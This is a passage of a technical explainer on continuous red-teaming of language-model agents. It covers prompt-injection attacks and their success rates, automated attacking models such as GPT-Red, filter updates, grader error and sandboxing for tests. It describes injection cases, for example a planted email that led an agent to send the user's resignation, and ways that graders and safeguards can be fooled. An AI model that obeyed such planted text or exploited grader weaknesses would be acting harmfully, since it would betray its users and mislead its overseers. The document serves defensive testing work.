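Google DeepMind also used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5. A fourth algorithm used successful triggers as examples to write thousands of new ones for other scenarios. To get a good response to each successful trigger, the researchers ran the model with the warning in place and kept responses that ignored the trigger and completed the user's task. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar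 tool.

The table shows the success rates, in percent, of new attacks developed against each model, with passport numbers as the target.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

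Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points across the six rows. An attacker would choose TAP, whose success rate fell by 46.2 points with the email tool but only 5.4 points with the calendar. Most of the protection against TAP therefore did not carry over to the calendar, which was missing from the training data. The two generations of Gemini also differ in other ways, so the effect of the fine-tuning alone is uncertain.

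Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks than with new ones. A set of 1,799 prompts with triggers developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without new attacks.

They cite the model's score on a public leaderboard, which matched those of other top models, as evidence that the training did not make it less useful. That score may not show whether an agent now rejects too many harmless instructions in emails. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for the warning on Gemini 2.0, so the training and the warning seem to work better together.

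A defence that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. Paraphrasing reduced the success rate of the Actor-Critic attack to 1% or less on Gemini 1.5, but the rate was 53.0% on Gemini 2.0, although that test used the calendar instead of email. The retrieved-data classifier's false-alarm rate also varied by model. On 1,000 spam emails without injected instructions, it was 82.1% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31.1% with the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. An operator who keeps the same filter when the model changes should therefore measure both attack success and false alarms again.

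Outside tests suggest that later Gemini models still have weaknesses. In Cisco's study, attacks by the user succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 18.1% of the time with a single message and 73.3% of the time over several. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on business tasks. PromptArmor claims it is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the other benchmarks have become too easy to measure this model's weaknesses, but the claim comes from the company that built the test.

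### Training an attacking model

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automates the search for attacks on an agent that reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, this model can try it in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises the attack and tries again, several times if necessary. Access to the agent's reasoning gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see it.

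The attacking model got the agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

When the search finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, concentrating on attacks that still succeed. It also uses the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and other safeguards. If the company observes a real attack, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process. By December 2025, one such cycle had produced a new version of the agent's model for all users of the browser. OpenAI gives no success rates before or after the update, so its account does not show how well the process works. The company says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

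OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a stronger attacking model. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models did so well on common robustness tests that the tests were no longer informative. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red trains at the same time as a group of defending models. It earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and still finish their original task. If defenders didn't have to finish the task, they could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

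OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. It says GPT-Red also changed prices and cancelled a customer's order on a real vending machine run by an AI agent. OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 on GPT-Red's attacks. It reports that one technique that worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time now works against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time, with no change in the rate of wrongful refusals.

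GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But its training included attacks from GPT-Red, so this figure may be a poor guide to how it handles attackers who work differently. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (thespacelab.tv, 2026) reports an outside test of indirect prompt injection by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 1.5% per attempt, or 30 times OpenAI's figure. This ratio is only a rough guide because the tests differ in several ways, including whether the attack is direct or indirect.

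### Updating a filter from a few examples

Operators can update a separate filter that blocks suspicious prompts faster than they can retrain a large model, because the filter is much smaller. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested in *Rapid Response* how much a filter could learn from a single example of each kind of jailbreak.

Researchers used six kinds of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o. A language model summarised the strategy in each example and wrote variants that applied it to other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind. The researchers then fine-tuned a filter on these variants and harmless prompts. The filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same form by a factor of more than 240. For altered forms that were not in its training data, such as requests in a different code, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

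When the researchers trained the filter on all the variants, about 1.3% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 12% when they trained it on repeated copies of the original examples. A simpler defence, which blocks prompts matching certain text patterns, worked well against attacks of the same form but much less well against altered ones.

All five methods in the study increased refusals of harmless prompts, but the fine-tuned filter did so the least. The researchers set the filter's threshold to keep the original refusal rate. They also took the harmless prompts for training and testing from the same collection, so the filter might refuse more often in a service with different users.

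The altered attacks were fixed in advance, so the experiment did not include an attacker who studied the updated filter. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the operator could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They point out that this approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges. It is a poor defence if a single harmful answer can cause serious damage, because the operator reacts only after an attack has worked.

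Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) also tried to automate the discovery step in *AdaptiveGuard*. They first showed why a filter needs updates. LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, caught 72% of 100 unsafe prompts in plain English, but between 12% and 50% after the researchers disguised them in three ways.

The AdaptiveGuard filter represents each prompt as a list of numbers and measures its distance from the typical safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If a prompt is further from both than 99% of the training prompts, the filter treats it as a possible new attack and updates itself. This method caught 95.5% of jailbreaks in a test with ten kinds. The reported precision implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts.

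AdaptiveGuard then needed a median of two updates, each using one prompt, to reach its best detection rate on a new kind of attack, though the hardest kind took 38. In another experiment, one filter learned all ten kinds in turn and detected 100% of each. But Yang and colleagues tested each kind just after the filter had learned it, so this result does not show whether later updates weakened protection against earlier attacks.

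The effect on harmless prompts is also unclear. Yang and colleagues report an F1 score of 85% on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. If unsafe prompts are the positive class, a filter that blocked every prompt would score 80%, and one that caught 85% of unsafe prompts but wrongly blocked 31% of safe ones would score 85%.

The experiment used only real jailbreaks for the updates. In deployment, some flagged prompts would be harmless but unusual, such as a question in a rare language, and training on them would increase wrongful refusals. Flagged prompts therefore need the same quarantine as other new training data, and the operator should measure the refusal rate on safe prompts separately after every update.

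### Running tests on each update

Several open-source tools can run attacks whenever an application changes. NVIDIA's garak is a command-line scanner that sends groups of test prompts, called probes, to a model and runs detectors on the answers. Microsoft's PyRIT is a Python library of attacks, prompt transformations and scoring methods that developers combine into their own tests, including multi-turn attacks. With Promptfoo, a team defines the prompts, the target and the pass conditions in a configuration file and can keep that file alongside the application's code.

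The pipeline can start any of these testing tools when someone changes the model, its system prompt, its filters or the tools it can call, and then pass the results to the release gate. Tests that use stored prompts are quick enough to run on every change. Attacks that search for new prompts take longer, so the operator might run them every night and before major releases.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each attack needs more than one run. Suppose an attack fails in all ten runs against the old version and succeeds in three of ten against the new one. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, three successes in twenty runs would all occur against the new version about 11% of the time. Among hundreds of stored attacks, some will show such a difference by chance, so the pipeline should rerun any attack that does before reporting a loss of protection.

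The tools offer so many attacks and transformations that choosing among them now takes a lot of work. The security company Dreadnode has built an agent that makes these choices based on a description of the goal. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, covering 68 harmful goals. Overall, 85% of the attacks succeeded, including every attack that used two of the three methods.

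The case shows how fast such tests can be, but it is much weaker evidence about current models, because Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025. The three hours covered only part of the framework's attacks, and a full assessment takes days. Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged whether they worked, which makes the 85% less certain. Dreadnode chose it because more cautious models sometimes refused to write attacks, even for legitimate tests. The company has not formally compared the agent with expert testers, and one of the paper's authors says skilled people are still better at unfamiliar attacks and long chains of reasoning.

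Cisco's study shows why the tests should include conversations as well as single prompts. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests on 15 models in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a role or escalate gradually. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against some of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
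|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1 | 88.3 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |

The ranking differs between the columns. Nova Micro is the worst of the five against single prompts but only third worst in conversations, so an operator who chose a model by testing it with single prompts could choose badly.

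Cisco also proposes a release gate that would hold back a model for review if the success rate of the most effective kinds of attack rose by more than three percentage points. A person would also review any model whose results for single prompts and conversations differed by more than 15 points, which was true of eight of the 15 models. The three-point rule needs large samples, because reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 23% takes about 2,900 independent attacks on each version. Cisco's study averaged 97 conversations per model. Running the same attacks on both versions would reduce the number needed, but a small test suite would still often miss a change of this size.

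### Results for models released in 2026

Published attack success rates depend on the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the safeguards in place. The table lists the rates for Claude Opus 5, whose system card Anthropic published in July 2026. The results come from reports by The Decoder and thespacelab.tv.

| Test | Attacks | Attempts | Added safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
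| Gray Swan, indirect injection | 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | 1 | None reported | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | The same | 15 | None reported | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, browser agent | 129 scenarios | Not stated | None | 3.7% |
| Anthropic, browser agent | 129 scenarios | Not stated | Input scan and action check | 0% |

In the Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 5's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, was 5.5%. The rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%, close to Opus 5's. These rates are much lower than those for Gemini in 2025, although the attacks were different. A low rate can still matter at scale. If an attacker sent one malicious email to each of 10,000 agents and 0.2% of the attacks worked, 20 users would be affected.

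The safeguards in the browser test are part of Anthropic's Auto Mode. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and the other can block dangerous actions. Without them, Opus 5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, at 3.7% against 0.93%, so the figure of zero does not apply to operators who use the model without Auto Mode. Even with the safeguards, if the 129 scenarios were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

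That estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Auto Mode in Anthropic's coding agent and found no successful attacks, but that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded with a targeted attack in roughly 60–80% of a small sample. Repeating the same scenarios makes the estimate for them more precise but cannot reveal a weakness that none of them tests.

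Results for newer models still show a gap between direct and indirect attacks. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. At the indirect rate, an agent that read 1,000 documents containing hostile instructions would follow the instructions in about 29 of them. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that mostly reads other people's text, and such an agent still needs limits on what it can do without the user's approval.

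## Keeping attacks, graders and test systems up to date

An attack success rate near zero can mean that the model resists attack, but it can also mean that the attacks are out of date, the grader misses successful attacks, or the attack code has stopped working. An operator who compares results over months or years therefore has to maintain the tests as well as the model.

### How an attack suite goes out of date

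Even a good attack suite becomes less informative over time, partly because it lacks new attacks. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Jailbreak Foundry* that engineers usually have to interpret each new paper, adapt the attack to their test framework and check the results. They may therefore not add an attack to a suite until weeks or months after its publication.

Developers also train models to resist the attacks they test with. Old attack prompts can lose most of their effect on a new version of a model while newly developed ones still work, as the Gemini results showed.

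Public test inputs can enter a model's training data too. A model that has seen AdvBench, a widely used public collection of harmful requests, in training may refuse those requests but answer new ones on the same subjects. To check for this, the tester can write private requests that match the public ones in subject and difficulty, then compare the attack success rates on the two sets.

The comparison needs care because sets of requests differ in other ways. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) ran the same attacks with requests from two public collections. The model did not refuse in 58.1% of cases with MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% with AdvBench. Adjusting for subject matter reduced the difference from 15.3 to 11.4 percentage points, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

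Some test inputs are unsuitable from the start. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten political requests from a published test set meant to contain only violations of AI companies' rules. They judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. A test suite that includes borderline or harmless requests counts some appropriate answers as successful attacks.

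### Admitting, withholding and retiring attacks

A suite stays current only if someone is responsible for each change. The table shows one possible schedule for a team that releases a model every month.

| Step | Owner | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for new attacks in papers, incident reports and live traffic | Security analyst | Every week | The attack fits the threat model |
| Reproduce the attack | Test engineer | Five working days after selection | Its success rate on the original target agrees with the published rate |
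| Admit it to the suite | Suite owner | Next monthly version | It succeeds where other attacks fail, or real attackers use it |
| Withhold some attacks | Evaluator outside the model team | On admission | Model developers cannot see the code or inputs |
| Retire old attacks | Suite owner | Quarterly review | The attack has added no successes of its own for a year |

Reproducing published attacks used to take the most work, but Fang and colleagues have largely automated it. In their system, one language model turns a paper into a plan, another writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones.

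That average combines larger differences in both directions. Individual rates ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. The procedure also favours high results, because the system tries to repair a reproduction only if it falls more than 10 points short, and keeps the new version if it does at least as well as the earlier one. It doesn't try to correct rates that are too high, although a lenient grader or extra attempts could be the reason. A team that adopts the method should investigate large gaps in both directions.

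Small tests make it harder to judge whether a reproduction is faithful. With 50 requests and a success rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about 14 points either way, so even a faithful reproduction can easily miss the published rate by 10 points.

Withheld attacks show whether a model resists attacks it wasn't trained on. Once the team uses a withheld attack to repair a model, that attack no longer serves this purpose and needs a replacement. The team should archive retired attacks so it can rerun them before major releases, because later training can weaken a model's protection against them.

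### Comparing results across suite versions

Suppose an operator tests an image classifier with 20-step PGD until March and switches to AutoAttack in April, but keeps running PGD alongside it until May. The operator also runs AutoAttack on the stored models from earlier months. The table shows the robust accuracies in percent.

| Release | Old suite (PGD) | New suite (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 52.0 | 46.1 |
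| February | 52.4 | 46.4 |
| March | 52.9 | 46.8 |
| April | 53.1 | 47.1 |
| May | 53.4 | 47.5 |

If the operator had published only the result from the suite in use each month, robust accuracy would have appeared to fall from 52.9% in March to 47.1% in April. The drop of 5.8 points has two parts:

$$47.1-52.9=\underbrace{(47.1-46.8)}_{\text{new model}}+\underbrace{(46.8-52.9)}_{\text{new suite}}=0.3-6.1.$$

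The stronger suite accounts for the whole fall, and the April model is, if anything, slightly more robust than the March one.

Rerunning the old models is more reliable than subtracting 6.1 points from all the older results, because a stronger suite lowers some models' scores much more than others'. In the AutoAttack results reported earlier, adding three more attacks to the cross-entropy attack lowered robust accuracy by 0.8 points for Mądry's model and 89.5 points for Pang's.

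To rerun old models, the operator needs to archive their weights, the code that prepares their inputs and their software environments. If the model is rented, the operator has to run both the old and new test suites on it before the supplier withdraws the old version. The operator should state in advance which suite decides releases, or a team could choose whichever result lets its model pass.

For a language model, the record of each result should include the version of the system tested, the number of attempts, the grader and the grading instructions. CleverHans, an early library of attacks, gets a new major version number when a bug fix changes a benchmark result, even if the code still runs as before (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016). Users should compare only results from the same major version.

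### Correcting for grader error

For language models, a change in the grader can distort the trend as much as a change in the attacks. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success rate, $t$ the share of successful attacks that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate $m$ is on average

$$m=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the grader catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. It counts 90 real successes and 45 of the 900 failures, so the measured rate is 13.5% instead of 10%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

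$$\alpha=\frac{m-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.135-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.10.$$

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to correct for errors in medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

With these error rates, the grader overstates attack success rates below one third and understates higher ones. If a model resisted every attack, the grader would still report a 5% success rate, so it could not be used to verify a claim that only 0.2% of attacks succeed. For such low rates, a better grader is a program that checks for a definite event, such as an agent sending a particular passport number to the attacker.

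Now suppose the operator installs a better grader, which catches 95% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones. The table shows how the measured rate, in percent, changes when the model and the attacks stay the same.

| True success rate | Old grader | New grader | Apparent change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 11.3 | −2.2 |
| 40 | 39.0 | 39.2 | +0.2 |
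| 80 | 73.0 | 76.4 | +3.4 |

The same grader update makes a fairly safe model look safer and a very vulnerable one look worse. The operator can separate this effect from a real change by having the old and new graders score the same stored responses, without rerunning the attacks.

### How many human labels the correction needs

The operator has to estimate $t$ and $f$ by comparing the grader's verdicts with people's on a sample of responses. The uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. In a simple version of the formula from Lee and colleagues, the variance of the corrected rate is

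$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{n_0}+\alpha^2\frac{t(1-t)}{n_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of attacks in the test, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of failed and successful attacks in the human-labelled sample.

In the example with 1,000 attacks, a sample of 100 failures and 100 successes gives a corrected rate of 10%, plus or minus about 5.2 points. With a perfect grader, the margin would be 1.9 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because failures are common. Labelling 180 failures and 20 successes instead reduces the margin to about 4.5 points for the same effort. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to choose this split.

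The correction can go wrong if the operator reuses old labels for a new model. For example, a retrained model might start adding disclaimers to its harmful answers, so that the grader catches only 60% of successful attacks. If the true success rate is still 10%, the measured rate falls to 10.5%. Correcting it with error rates estimated from the old labels gives 6.5%, which wrongly suggests that the model has become more robust.

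Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when language models graded exam answers. He measured a grader's quality by $t-f$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 when grading Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

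A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look easier to attack when both are equally vulnerable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each system and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the grader correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, while the corresponding rates for the second system are 76% and 16%. A release gate therefore needs freshly labelled responses from both the current model and the candidate.

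### How reliable graders are

Recent studies have found much larger errors than those in the example. Bin Safi had eight graders sort the same responses, 900 from each of two models, into refusals, evasive answers, compliant answers and gibberish. The table shows the percentage of responses that some of the graders labelled as compliant.

| Grader | Responses from Qwen2.5-7B | Responses from Gemma-3-12B |
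|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0 | 19.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8 | 18.2 |

The smallest graders mostly misclassified compliant answers as evasive. Many attacks ask for harmful information in the form of a story or a historical account, and the grading instructions mention fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion. The small graders seem to have classified answers by these signs and missed the harmful content.

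High agreement between two graders can hide a fault in one of them. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of Gemma-3-12B's responses as compliant, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them because most were refusals, which both graders recognised. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader used each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed the problem immediately.

The study has no definitive labels to establish which grader is right. Human annotators labelled small samples of the responses and found more compliance than Gemini 2.5 Flash did on the same items, 27.1% against 16.5% for one model and 28.2% against 14.9% for the other. Even a grader in the middle of the table may therefore miss many successful attacks.

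*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of harmful responses, but only 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose language models wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses, but caught between 6% and 65% of harmful ones. The comparison favours the classifier because its developers assembled these responses to validate it, and Gao did not tune the instructions for the other graders.

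An attacker, or a model that habitually adds disclaimers, can also mislead a grader. When Gao put a sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers, the general-purpose graders changed their verdicts on 39–88% of the answers they had previously caught. The classifier's verdict almost never changed, but an attack that used the classifier's gradients to choose extra text changed it on 21 of 30 answers. An attacking model trained against a fixed grader is likely to find such weaknesses.

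Gao suggests correcting a reported success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. This works badly when successful attacks are rarer than in the labelled sample. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If only 2% of attacks succeeded, the classifier would flag roughly 17.5% of responses, and multiplying by the precision of 83.5% would still give 14.6%. The formula that uses both error rates would give the correct 2%.

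*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports that four specialised graders were right little more than half the time on responses to attacks. People labelled 6,642 responses for the study, all of which another grader had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, so the graders would probably be more accurate on a complete set of responses. The result still matters for attacks that make many attempts, because they search for responses the grader will flag.

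Even a small false-alarm rate in a grader becomes a serious problem when a test makes many attempts at each request. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and the test counts an attack as successful when any of 20 responses is flagged, a safe model would appear to fail on about 64% of requests. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting the attack as successful. Using several graders helps less, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

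The crudest graders only check whether a response lacks typical words of refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language. The attacks' measured success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model assessed the content of the answers. Of the 50 responses the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

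### When two success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect grader, two success rates may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an older one, GCG. The new attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG was given only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the figures don't show which attack is better.

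They also asked Llama 2 the same unmodified harmful questions 50 times each, with a setting that made its word choice very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison on that model reached 88%, though with a different grader. A new attack that uses many attempts should therefore have to beat simple repetition before it is added to a test suite.

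Nguyen and colleagues show that the number of attempts can change how attacks rank. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request was 32 points ahead of one that embeds the request in a story, but the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses and the story attack only one. When each could generate up to five, the rewriting attack was 50 points behind. The second test also gave the rewriting attack fewer separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

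Raising the limit from one attempt to ten therefore changes the test suite. The operator should give the suite a new version number and rerun the old models, as they would for a new attack.

### Checking that the test system works

A test can also change because of its software or its random choices. The table gives a check for each common problem.

| Problem | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
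| Random outputs | Test the same version twice | The two results differ by as much as a typical change between versions |
| Changed software | Retest a stored reference model after every upgrade | Its result moves outside the usual range |
| Hosted model changes without notice | Send a fixed set of prompts every day | The share of refusals shifts |
| Attack code fails silently | Attack a deliberately weak model in every run | The weak model resists |
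| Grader stops working properly | Include responses with known labels | The grader's error rates change |

Making a model's outputs deterministic removes random variation but can hide a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests once, without a jailbreak, and no grader counted a success. When they asked each request 100 times at an ordinary setting, the language-model grader counted a success on half of the requests. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the true share may be lower. Deterministic runs are useful for finding software faults, but security tests should use the same settings as the live service.

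The same attack can vary in strength between software libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that Auto-PGD was close to the best attack in one library and much weaker in IBM's ART. *AttackBench* traced a similar gap to ART's default of five restarts instead of one, which used up the permitted queries before the attack had tried smaller perturbations. More restarts would normally make an attack stronger, so reading the settings would not have revealed the problem. The pipeline should therefore pin the version of every library it uses.

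Schwinn and colleagues left hosted models out of their study because suppliers often update or withdraw them without notice, and because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. The daily check can use mostly harmless prompts near the boundary of what the model refuses. Reliably detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 20% takes about 200 responses from before the change and 200 from after it. An operator who uses a hosted model as a grader needs to run the same check on it.

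The choice of deliberately weak model depends on the test. For an image classifier, it can be a network with ordinary training, whose robust accuracy should be close to zero. For an agent, it can be a short program that obeys every instruction it reads, so the attack success rate must be 100%. A second program that refuses everything should have a rate of 0%, and any other result points to a fault in the grader. If either program gives the wrong result, the pipeline should discard the run.

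A weak reference model reveals only gross faults in an attack, because even a badly weakened attack may still defeat it. A hardened reference model reveals smaller faults. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so if a run reports 50%, the attack has probably lost some of its strength. Neither reference model can show that the attack works on a new candidate with misleading gradients. The warning signs from Pintor and colleagues are meant to detect attacks that fail in this way.

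### Containing an agent during a test

A successful test attack on an image classifier produces a wrong label, but one on an agent may make it send a message, spend money or delete a file. If an attack like GPT-Red's on the vending machine hit a business that had not agreed to the test, whoever ran the test would have caused a security incident.

The test environment should contain copies of data, invented accounts and passwords that work nowhere else. It should block every outside connection except those on a short list, and someone must be able to stop the run from outside the environment. Before each run, a small program can try to reach an outside address the operator owns, and the run should start only if the attempt fails. The attacking model should have the same limits as the agent, since it also searches for actions its designers did not foresee.

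Blocking internet access is not enough if the agent has a live connection to another system. The Model Context Protocol, discussed in an explainer by SC Media, is a standard way to connect models to files, databases and business applications. Hostile text from one connected tool can change what the agent does with another. An isolated agent with access to a real mailbox could still email customers, so the operator has to replace each connected service with a copy. Copies may behave differently from the real services, and a final test with a few real but harmless accounts can reveal the differences.

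Test records also need protection. Help Net Security reports that Dreadnode published harmful outputs from its test of Llama Scout, including malicious code and instructions for chemical synthesis, without first consulting Meta. It also says that automated tests look much like attacks by hostile agents, and tools for detecting such activity are immature. The operator's security staff should know when a test is running and how to recognise its traffic, or they may mistake a real attack for part of the test.

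### How often organisations test

Many organisations still plan their staff and budgets around annual or quarterly attack tests, according to Help Net Security. If new attacks appear steadily through the year, an attack goes untested for an average of six months with annual tests and about six weeks with quarterly ones. SC Media recommends measuring a model's behaviour at release and then attacking it again at regular intervals.

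Automation has moved much of the work from configuring attacks to checking the results. Help Net Security gives the example of a dashboard showing 232 critical findings. If a specialist needed half an hour to review each, the whole list would take 116 hours, or about three working weeks. Some findings would be grader errors, and others would pose little risk in the organisation's own service. A team that can review 20 findings a week may therefore gain more from a small suite with a well-tested grader than from running hundreds of attacks every night.
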